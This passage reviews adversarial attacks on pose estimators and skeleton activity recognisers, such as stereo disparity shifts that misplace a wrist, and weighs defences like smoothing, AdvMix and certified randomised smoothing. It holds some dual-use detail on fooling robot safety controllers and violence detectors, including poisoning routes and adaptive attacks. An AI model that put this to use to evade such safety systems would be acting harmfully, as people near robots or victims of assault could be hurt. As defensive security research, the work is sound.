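A robot that shares a workspace with people has to keep away from them or stop before it hits them. Certified methods currently assume that a person could move in the worst possible way at any moment, which makes the robot slow. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes using estimated posture instead. A network estimates the 2D joint positions in both images from a stereo camera, along with the uncertainty of each position. The system combines the two views into a 3D skeleton, predicts how the person will move, and gives a safety controller a set of regions that should contain the body.

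The regions come from conformal prediction, which makes them large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, say 99%. This guarantee assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set the size of the regions. An attacker looks for images that break this assumption. The system also checks for unfamiliar inputs, and an adversarial test would have to establish whether that check catches perturbations made to avoid it.

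Stereo vision makes small errors matter more. With invented but realistic numbers, take two cameras 12 cm apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a wrist 2 metres away. The wrist's horizontal positions in the two images differ by

$$d=\frac{1000\times 0.12}{2}=60\ \text{pixels}.$$

If an attack shifts the wrist by 6 pixels in one image, the difference becomes 54 pixels and the estimated distance becomes 120/54, or about 2.22 metres, so the robot places the hand 22 cm too far away. A head at that distance would be about 100 pixels tall, so PCKh would count the shifted wrist as correct. The two views would also remain geometrically consistent, because the shift is along the line where the system searches for matching points.

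If a robot's safety system misses a person, the robot can crush their hand, whereas a false alarm stops production for a few seconds. Designers can therefore have the robot stop whenever the pose estimate is uncertain. A saboteur could trigger these stops to halt a production line, and workers tired of constant stops may want to weaken the system. Both would probably find easier ways than an adversarial perturbation. There seems to be no published adversarial test of a pose-based safety controller for robots.

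### Detecting violence or distress

Surveillance systems can pass a skeleton sequence to a recogniser that looks for kicks, punches or signs of illness. This use gives an attacker the strongest motive, because someone planning an assault wants the system to miss it. They also control their own clothes and movements. If the alarm fails, a victim may wait longer for help. A false alarm can send guards or police to confront an innocent person.

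Safety monitoring is also the use with the most relevant tests, although none of them involved a working surveillance system. The attacks on skeleton data showed that small changes can cause a kick to be labeled "drinking water", and the backdoor experiment caused similar errors with people in front of a sensor. In one of its illustrations, a person who bends sideways while performing "shoot with gun" gets the label "salute". The nearest example for distress is the rendered video in which a throw was labeled "back pain", which a distress monitor would treat as an emergency.

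An assailant would rarely have the recogniser's weights or its training data. Zhang and colleagues list three ways to reach training data: breaking in, posting altered material online where developers may collect it, and working for a cloud provider that stores it. All three require planning long before the assault. Hiding from the person detector takes less preparation, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes got past several defences. But such clothing is conspicuous to anyone watching the screen.

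### A WiFi pose estimator under adversarial noise

Cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms raise privacy concerns, so some researchers estimate posture from WiFi signals. A body changes the signals that bounce off it, and a network can learn to infer the positions of the joints from those changes. In *Seeing Through WiFi*, Gian, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, WiLHPE, on labels from a camera-based pose estimator. They then applied the gradient sign methods to recorded signals from MM-Fi, a dataset of 40 people performing 27 activities.

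Without an attack, WiLHPE placed 86% of the joints correctly. After a four-step attack at ε = 0.3, it still placed about 77% correctly, while a version with ordinary convolutional layers fell to about 50%. The two versions differ only in a component that adjusts the network's filters to each input, so that component apparently made WiLHPE more robust.

The score is lenient, since a joint counts as correct if it is within half a torso length of its true position. That is roughly 25 cm for an adult, about twice the tolerance of PCKh. Even so, WiLHPE gets only 47% of hands right on clean signals, compared with about 95% of hips and knees. A system that has to know where a person's hands are couldn't rely on it even without an attack.

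Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 had about the same effect as the attack, leaving 78% of the joints correct. The attack therefore needed less than half the strength to do the same damage, a much smaller advantage than in images. This may be partly because a WiFi sample has fewer than 10,000 values, so the √n estimate limits the advantage to a factor of about 100.

The attack also ran for at most 12 steps. Its effect levelled off after about four, but a longer or better-tuned attack might do more harm. Gian and colleagues added the noise to recordings rather than transmitting it. An attacker with a radio would have to transmit a signal that still produced the right perturbation at the receiver after bouncing off the walls and the person. This experiment doesn't show whether that is possible.

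### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a required score or a particular test.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, or if its use appears on a list in Annex III of the Act. The four uses fare differently under the text adopted in 2024:

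- A fall detector is covered if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A consumer camera with a fall alert may not be.
- Driver monitoring built into a car is largely outside Article 15, because the Act leaves vehicles to their own approval rules. A system that an employer uses to evaluate drivers' behaviour is on the list.
- A robot's pose-based safety function is covered if the machinery rules require an outside assessment.
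- Violence detection has no entry of its own. It could be covered if the system also identifies people remotely or infers emotions, such as distress, from biometric data.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a monitoring system installed today may never have to meet Article 15.

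## What makes pose and activity models harder to fool?

The EU AI Act leaves providers to decide which measures to take against adversarial examples. Researchers have tested several such measures on pose estimators and activity recognisers. Some change the input or inspect the output of a trained model, and others change how the model is trained. Most of the tests used attackers who did not know about the defence, and some used only blur, noise or covered body parts, with no attacker.

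### Flipping and smoothing the image

Shah and colleagues tried only defences that need almost no computation. One is flipping, in which the system mirrors the image, estimates the pose and mirrors the skeleton back. Perturbations computed for a single image cut the networks' scores to 5% to 10% of their clean values, and flipping raised them to 70% to 75%.

A defender might not get the same result. The paper compares a perturbation with its "flipped version", so the experiment may have mirrored only the perturbation and added it to the original photograph. A defender receives the photograph and perturbation already combined and can only mirror them together.

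Flipping the image offers no protection against universal perturbations, which are just as harmful when mirrored and require the least computation to run on a live camera feed.

Many developers run the estimator on the image and its mirror image and average the heatmaps, because this slightly improves accuracy. Shah and colleagues left this step out, so a deployed system may resist short attacks somewhat better than they measured. In the earlier wrist example, the attack changes the scores at the true and false positions to 0.69 and 0.71. If the mirrored image still gives 0.80 and 0.60, the averages are 0.745 and 0.655, and the estimator still places the wrist correctly. A longer attack that changes the scores to 0.20 and 0.90 still succeeds, with averages of 0.50 and 0.75.

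Smoothing replaces each pixel value with an average over its neighbourhood. If a perturbation adds or subtracts 8 brightness levels at random, averaging over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels reduces the typical change to 8/√9, or about 2.7 levels. The photograph changes little except at edges and in fine textures. Shah and colleagues say that smoothing worked well against both image-specific and universal perturbations, but they don't report scores, the filter strength or the accuracy on smoothed clean images.

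Simple changes to the input helped the video recognisers in VCR-Bench very little.

### Can the shape of a heatmap reveal an attack?

A system could also reject a frame if the attack left traces in the heatmaps. Shah and colleagues tested this on the eight-stack hourglass by comparing each heatmap with an ideal Gaussian bump centred on the predicted joint. They treated the heatmap scores $h_c$ as unnormalised log probabilities and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

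$$D=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{h_c}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}.$$

Here $p$ comes from the network's heatmap and $q$ from the ideal bump. The mean divergence was 0.00064 on clean images, 0.00090 under untargeted attack and 0.00102 under targeted attack. Shah and colleagues concluded that the bumps had kept their shape and that this method can't reliably detect an attack.

Whether a detector can use the 41% and 60% rises in mean divergence depends on how much the divergence varies between clean images, which the paper doesn't report. If the values follow a normal distribution and the detector may raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images, it would catch only 22% of the untargeted attacks with a standard deviation of 0.0003, but almost all of them with a standard deviation of 0.00005.

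The measure may also be too insensitive. Heatmap scores lie mostly between 0 and 1, so the conversion makes the top cell at most about 2.7 times as probable as an empty one. By this formula, adding a complete second peak to a perfect heatmap raises the divergence by only about 0.0006 if the peaks have a standard deviation of one cell. A detector that compared the two highest peaks would be more sensitive to the double peaks that targeted attacks often leave, but it would also raise false alarms on clean images in which the left and right wrists look alike.

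For bottom-up systems, the number of people in the output is another possible warning sign. Ten steps at ε = 8 produced an average of 119 people per image, which is easy to flag. But the count can stay plausible for a busy street while precision falls. A single step at the same ε halved HigherHRNet's precision with only 3.9 people per image in the output, and ten steps at ε = 0.25 did similar damage with 6.1.

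### Training on blur, noise and bad weather

*When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measures how well pose estimators handle ordinary image problems. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to three existing datasets at five strengths. The resulting benchmarks are COCO-C, MPII-C and OCHuman-C, the last based on images in which people heavily overlap.

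The average precision of a top-down system with the HRNet-W32 network fell from 74.4 on clean images to a mean of 53.0 across all corruptions in COCO-C. Zoom blur did the most harm, lowering precision to 19.2, and brightness changes did the least, lowering it to 70.3. Defocus blur lowered it to 46.9, so a defender who smooths images has to keep the filter weak.

The same paper introduces AdvMix, a training method meant to reduce these losses. For each training image, it works as follows:

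1. The method makes two altered copies, using one technique that blanks out a grid of squares and another that applies a mixture of standard image changes.
2. A second network, the generator, chooses how much each copy and the original contribute at every pixel, and blends them into one image.
3. The pose estimator trains on the blend, while the generator trains to make the estimator's error as large as possible.
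4. A frozen copy of the estimator, trained earlier on clean images, provides extra target heatmaps so that accuracy on clean images does not suffer.

Only training uses the generator and the frozen copy, so the finished estimator runs as fast as before. The table shows average precision on COCO and COCO-C.

| Model | Clean, standard training | Clean, AdvMix | Corrupted, standard training | Corrupted, AdvMix |
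|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (top-down) | 70.4 | 70.1 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HRNet-W32 (top-down) | 74.4 | 74.7 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| HigherHRNet-W32 (bottom-up) | 67.1 | 68.3 | 39.9 | 45.4 |

AdvMix raises every model's score on corrupted images with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the corrupted scores remain far below the clean ones. Part of the gain comes from blending the copies, even without adversarial training between the two networks. On HRNet-W32 with the true person boxes, the score on corrupted images was 53.3 with standard training, 54.2 when the copies were blended with equal weights, and 55.9 with AdvMix.

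The word "adversarial" in the paper's subtitle refers to that contest. Adversarial training in the usual sense means training on adversarial examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each training image, the inner maximum in adversarial training searches for the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and training then updates the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the perturbed image. The AdvMix generator can only blend three given images, so it never produces the finely coordinated pixel changes of a gradient attack. Wang and colleagues tested AdvMix only on corruptions, and whether it protects against attacks is unknown.

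### Why resistance to noise is not resistance to attack

HigherHRNet withstood Gaussian noise much better than an adversarial attack. Under the noise, the model kept 51% of its clean precision, averaged over the five strengths. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a ten-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level left the same design with 7.8%.

The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, as the linear approximation in the first section showed, while an attacker's changes all push the output in the same direction. A network can therefore become much less sensitive to typical noise but remain sensitive to the specific combination of changes an attacker would use.

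Model size may also affect the two kinds of robustness differently. On COCO-C, larger networks were generally more robust and more accurate, but LatentStealth harmed the largest SMPLer-X body model more than the smallest.

Training on noise could still help against weak attacks. Mroczek and Kepski's OKS Attack lowered the activity accuracy of the YOLO-Pose models, and random noise alone accounted for about half of that loss. A pose estimator more robust to noise might recover part of it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

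Even among ordinary corruptions, training on some types gives a model little protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained HRNet on four of the benchmark's corruptions: Gaussian noise, defocus blur, snow and changed contrast. Precision rose from 56.2 to 65.6 on snowy images, but it fell from 66.2 to 65.8 on foggy images and from 57.1 to 52.2 on JPEG-compressed ones.

### Training on hidden body parts

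Occlusion, where an object or another person hides part of the body, is another ordinary problem. In *Tilting at windmills*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Pytel (2020) covered parts of people in COCO images. Some tests hid a single joint under a small circle, and others hid a whole body part under a rectangle. The cover was a blur, black, or the image's average colour.

Covering the nose in black lowered HRNet's average precision by almost 5 points, more than covering any other joint. It also lowered the left eye's score about twice as much as covering the left eye did. Blacking out the upper body lowered average precision by more than 44 points. Gradient attacks produced nearly the opposite result, with the head among the hardest joints to displace. The scoring may explain some of this, because 5 of COCO's 17 keypoints are on the head and the nose helps locate the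 other four.

Pytel calls these tests attacks, but the covers aren't based on the network's weaknesses. They also remove information. If a black rectangle hides a wrist, even a perfect model can only estimate its position from the rest of the body, whereas a small perturbation leaves the wrist visible. Results under occlusion therefore don't show whether training can help against perturbations.

Pytel then trained HRNet on images with similar covers and, in a variant called PartMix, on images with another person's body part pasted over the original. On ordinary images, precision rose at most from 74.3 to 74.5. On images with covered parts, PartMix and the version with plain rectangles reduced the loss by more than 5%. Training on blurred joints helped against blurred joints but made no significant difference when the joints were blacked out or filled with the average colour.

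The thesis's subtitle, that data augmentation "does not help with occlusions", is therefore too strong. Training on hidden parts helped, but left much of the problem unsolved. The gains may also be smaller for natural occlusions, because training and testing both used rectangular covers.

### Adding noise to the skeleton

Zheng and colleagues, who designed the attack that makes a kick look like drinking water, also proposed a defence. It works with an existing skeleton recogniser, without retraining:

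1. The system makes 50 copies of the skeleton sequence and adds different Gaussian noise to each.
2. It smooths each copy over five or seven neighbouring frames.
3. It runs the recogniser on every copy, adds up the scores for each activity and reports the activity with the highest total.

The noise can push a perturbed sequence back across the boundary between two activities, especially if the attack stopped soon after crossing it. Smoothing then removes some of the noise and perturbation, because real movements change little between frames. The table shows accuracy on NTU with noise of standard deviation 0.01.

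| Recogniser and test set | No attack, no defence | Untargeted attack, with defence | Targeted attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCN, new camera view | 91.1% | 62.0% | 79.4% |
| HCN, new people | 86.5% | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| 2s-AGCN, new camera view | 95.1% | 51.0% | 60.8% |
| 2s-AGCN, new people | 88.5% | 42.1% | 42.2% |

Without the defence, the untargeted attack succeeded every time, so these are large improvements. The paper says the defence raises accuracy to over 60% under different settings, but only 6 of its 16 results exceed 60%. It also doesn't report how much accuracy the unmodified recognisers lose on clean sequences when the defence is on.

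### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Adding noise has another advantage, which is that it can provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a recogniser reports the label that wins most often over many noisy copies. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. No perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

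can then change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The guarantee, called a certificate, holds whatever method the attacker uses and however much the attacker knows. Because the system estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, it holds with a chosen confidence, usually 95%.

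The stronger noise in the tests of the plug-in defence had σ = 0.02. At that level, even probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a certified radius of only 0.047, while the untargeted attack on HCN had an average size of about 0.3. The certificate therefore covers hardly any of the plug-in defence's good results, which come from experiment.

Certifying a larger radius requires much stronger noise, which the recogniser must learn to handle. Zheng and colleagues retrained HCN on noisy skeletons, which reduced its accuracy on clean sequences by 10% to 20%. About half of the test sequences then had a correct label that no perturbation up to size 0.5 could change. Because certification used 1,000 noisy copies of each sequence, the researchers tested it mainly on HCN.

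A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over 75 coordinates in 60 frames, is about 0.0075 per coordinate, or 7 to 8 mm if the units are metres. That is comparable to the small perturbations in the CIASA experiments. A limit of 0.5 doesn't cover the targeted attacks on the original HCN, which were slightly larger at 0.63 to 0.67, or a person who moves both feet 25 cm out of place throughout the clip, a change of about 2.7.

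### Training on altered bone lengths

Tanaka and colleagues used adversarial training in the strict sense. They trained two recognisers, ST-GCN and SGN, on HDM05 motions whose bone lengths their own attack had changed by up to 10%, then ran the attack again. ST-GCN, which had been extremely vulnerable, became about as robust as normally trained SGN. SGN also became harder to fool, even when the attack could change bone lengths by more than 10%.

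Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Tanaka and colleagues present ST-GCN as a counterexample because its clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.8%. However, the clean accuracy of the other model, SGN, fell from 96.1% to 95.5%. The test set had only about 230 sequences, so the gain amounts to about nine sequences and the loss to one or two.

ST-GCN also started from a low baseline, because its standard training included no altered skeletons. Training it on randomly rotated skeletons raised its accuracy to the same 89.8%. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples resemble ordinary data augmentation when the attacker can change only about 30 numbers. This is plausible for bones, because people's thighs differ in length, and a network that learns to ignore such differences should also do better on new people. Pixel perturbations don't resemble any variation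 in ordinary photographs, so the benefit may not carry over to pose estimators.

The paper tests the retrained recognisers only against the bone-length attack. An attack that changes bone angles or the timing of the movement, as CIASA and SMART do, might still succeed.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can attack the model and the defence together. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. If the defence transforms the input at random, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over the possible transformations $t$:

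$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,t(y)\big)\Big],$$

where $t(y)$ is the correct output for the transformed input. For flipping, there are only two cases, the original and the mirrored image. Mirroring only rearranges pixels, so gradients pass through it without difficulty, and the attack takes about twice as much computation. For the noisy skeletons, the attacker would average the gradient over perhaps 50 copies at each step. That is slow but feasible for someone altering a recording.

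| Defence | Did the tested attack take account of it? | What an informed attacker could try |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | No | Use gradients from both views |
| Smoothing the image | None reported | Use broad patterns that survive averaging |
| Checking heatmap shape | No | Penalise misshapen or double peaks |
| AdvMix | No attack tested | Compute gradients on the retrained model |
| Training on hidden parts | No, the covers were fixed | Search for the most harmful cover |
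| Noise and smoothing for skeletons | None reported | Average gradients over noisy copies |
| Training on altered bone lengths | Yes, but only by changing bone lengths | Change joint angles or timing |

Nobody seems to have tested these defences against the attacks in the last column, so how much protection would remain is unknown. Some might remain, because a perturbation that has to work in both views, or on 50 noisy copies, must meet more conditions within the same budget.

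A defence can succeed against an old attack for reasons that have little to do with the model's robustness. The untargeted attack by Zheng and colleagues gains nothing further once the wrong label's score exceeds the right one's by a margin the attacker sets. If the margin is small, almost any disturbance of the input may restore the right label, so a defence that adds noise looks effective. The attacker can respond by raising the margin. Tanaka and colleagues' attack could also be made stronger, because it normally stops as soon as the label changes.

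Defences that block gradients can also make a model look more robust than it is. *QCLR* (2026), a defence for skeleton recognisers that learn without labels, adds a plug-in module based on quantisation, which maps continuous values to a limited set of levels. Quantisation can remove a small perturbation, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a standard gradient attack may fail even if harmful perturbations still exist. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or uses a search that needs no gradients.

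The attacks have also changed. The plug-in noise defence dates from 2020 and bone-length training from 2021, so neither was originally tested against the 2026 attack by Chang and colleagues, which adds no noise-like perturbation to the motion. Smoothing over a few frames, a natural remedy for trembling joints, may do little against a perturbed movement that is already smooth.
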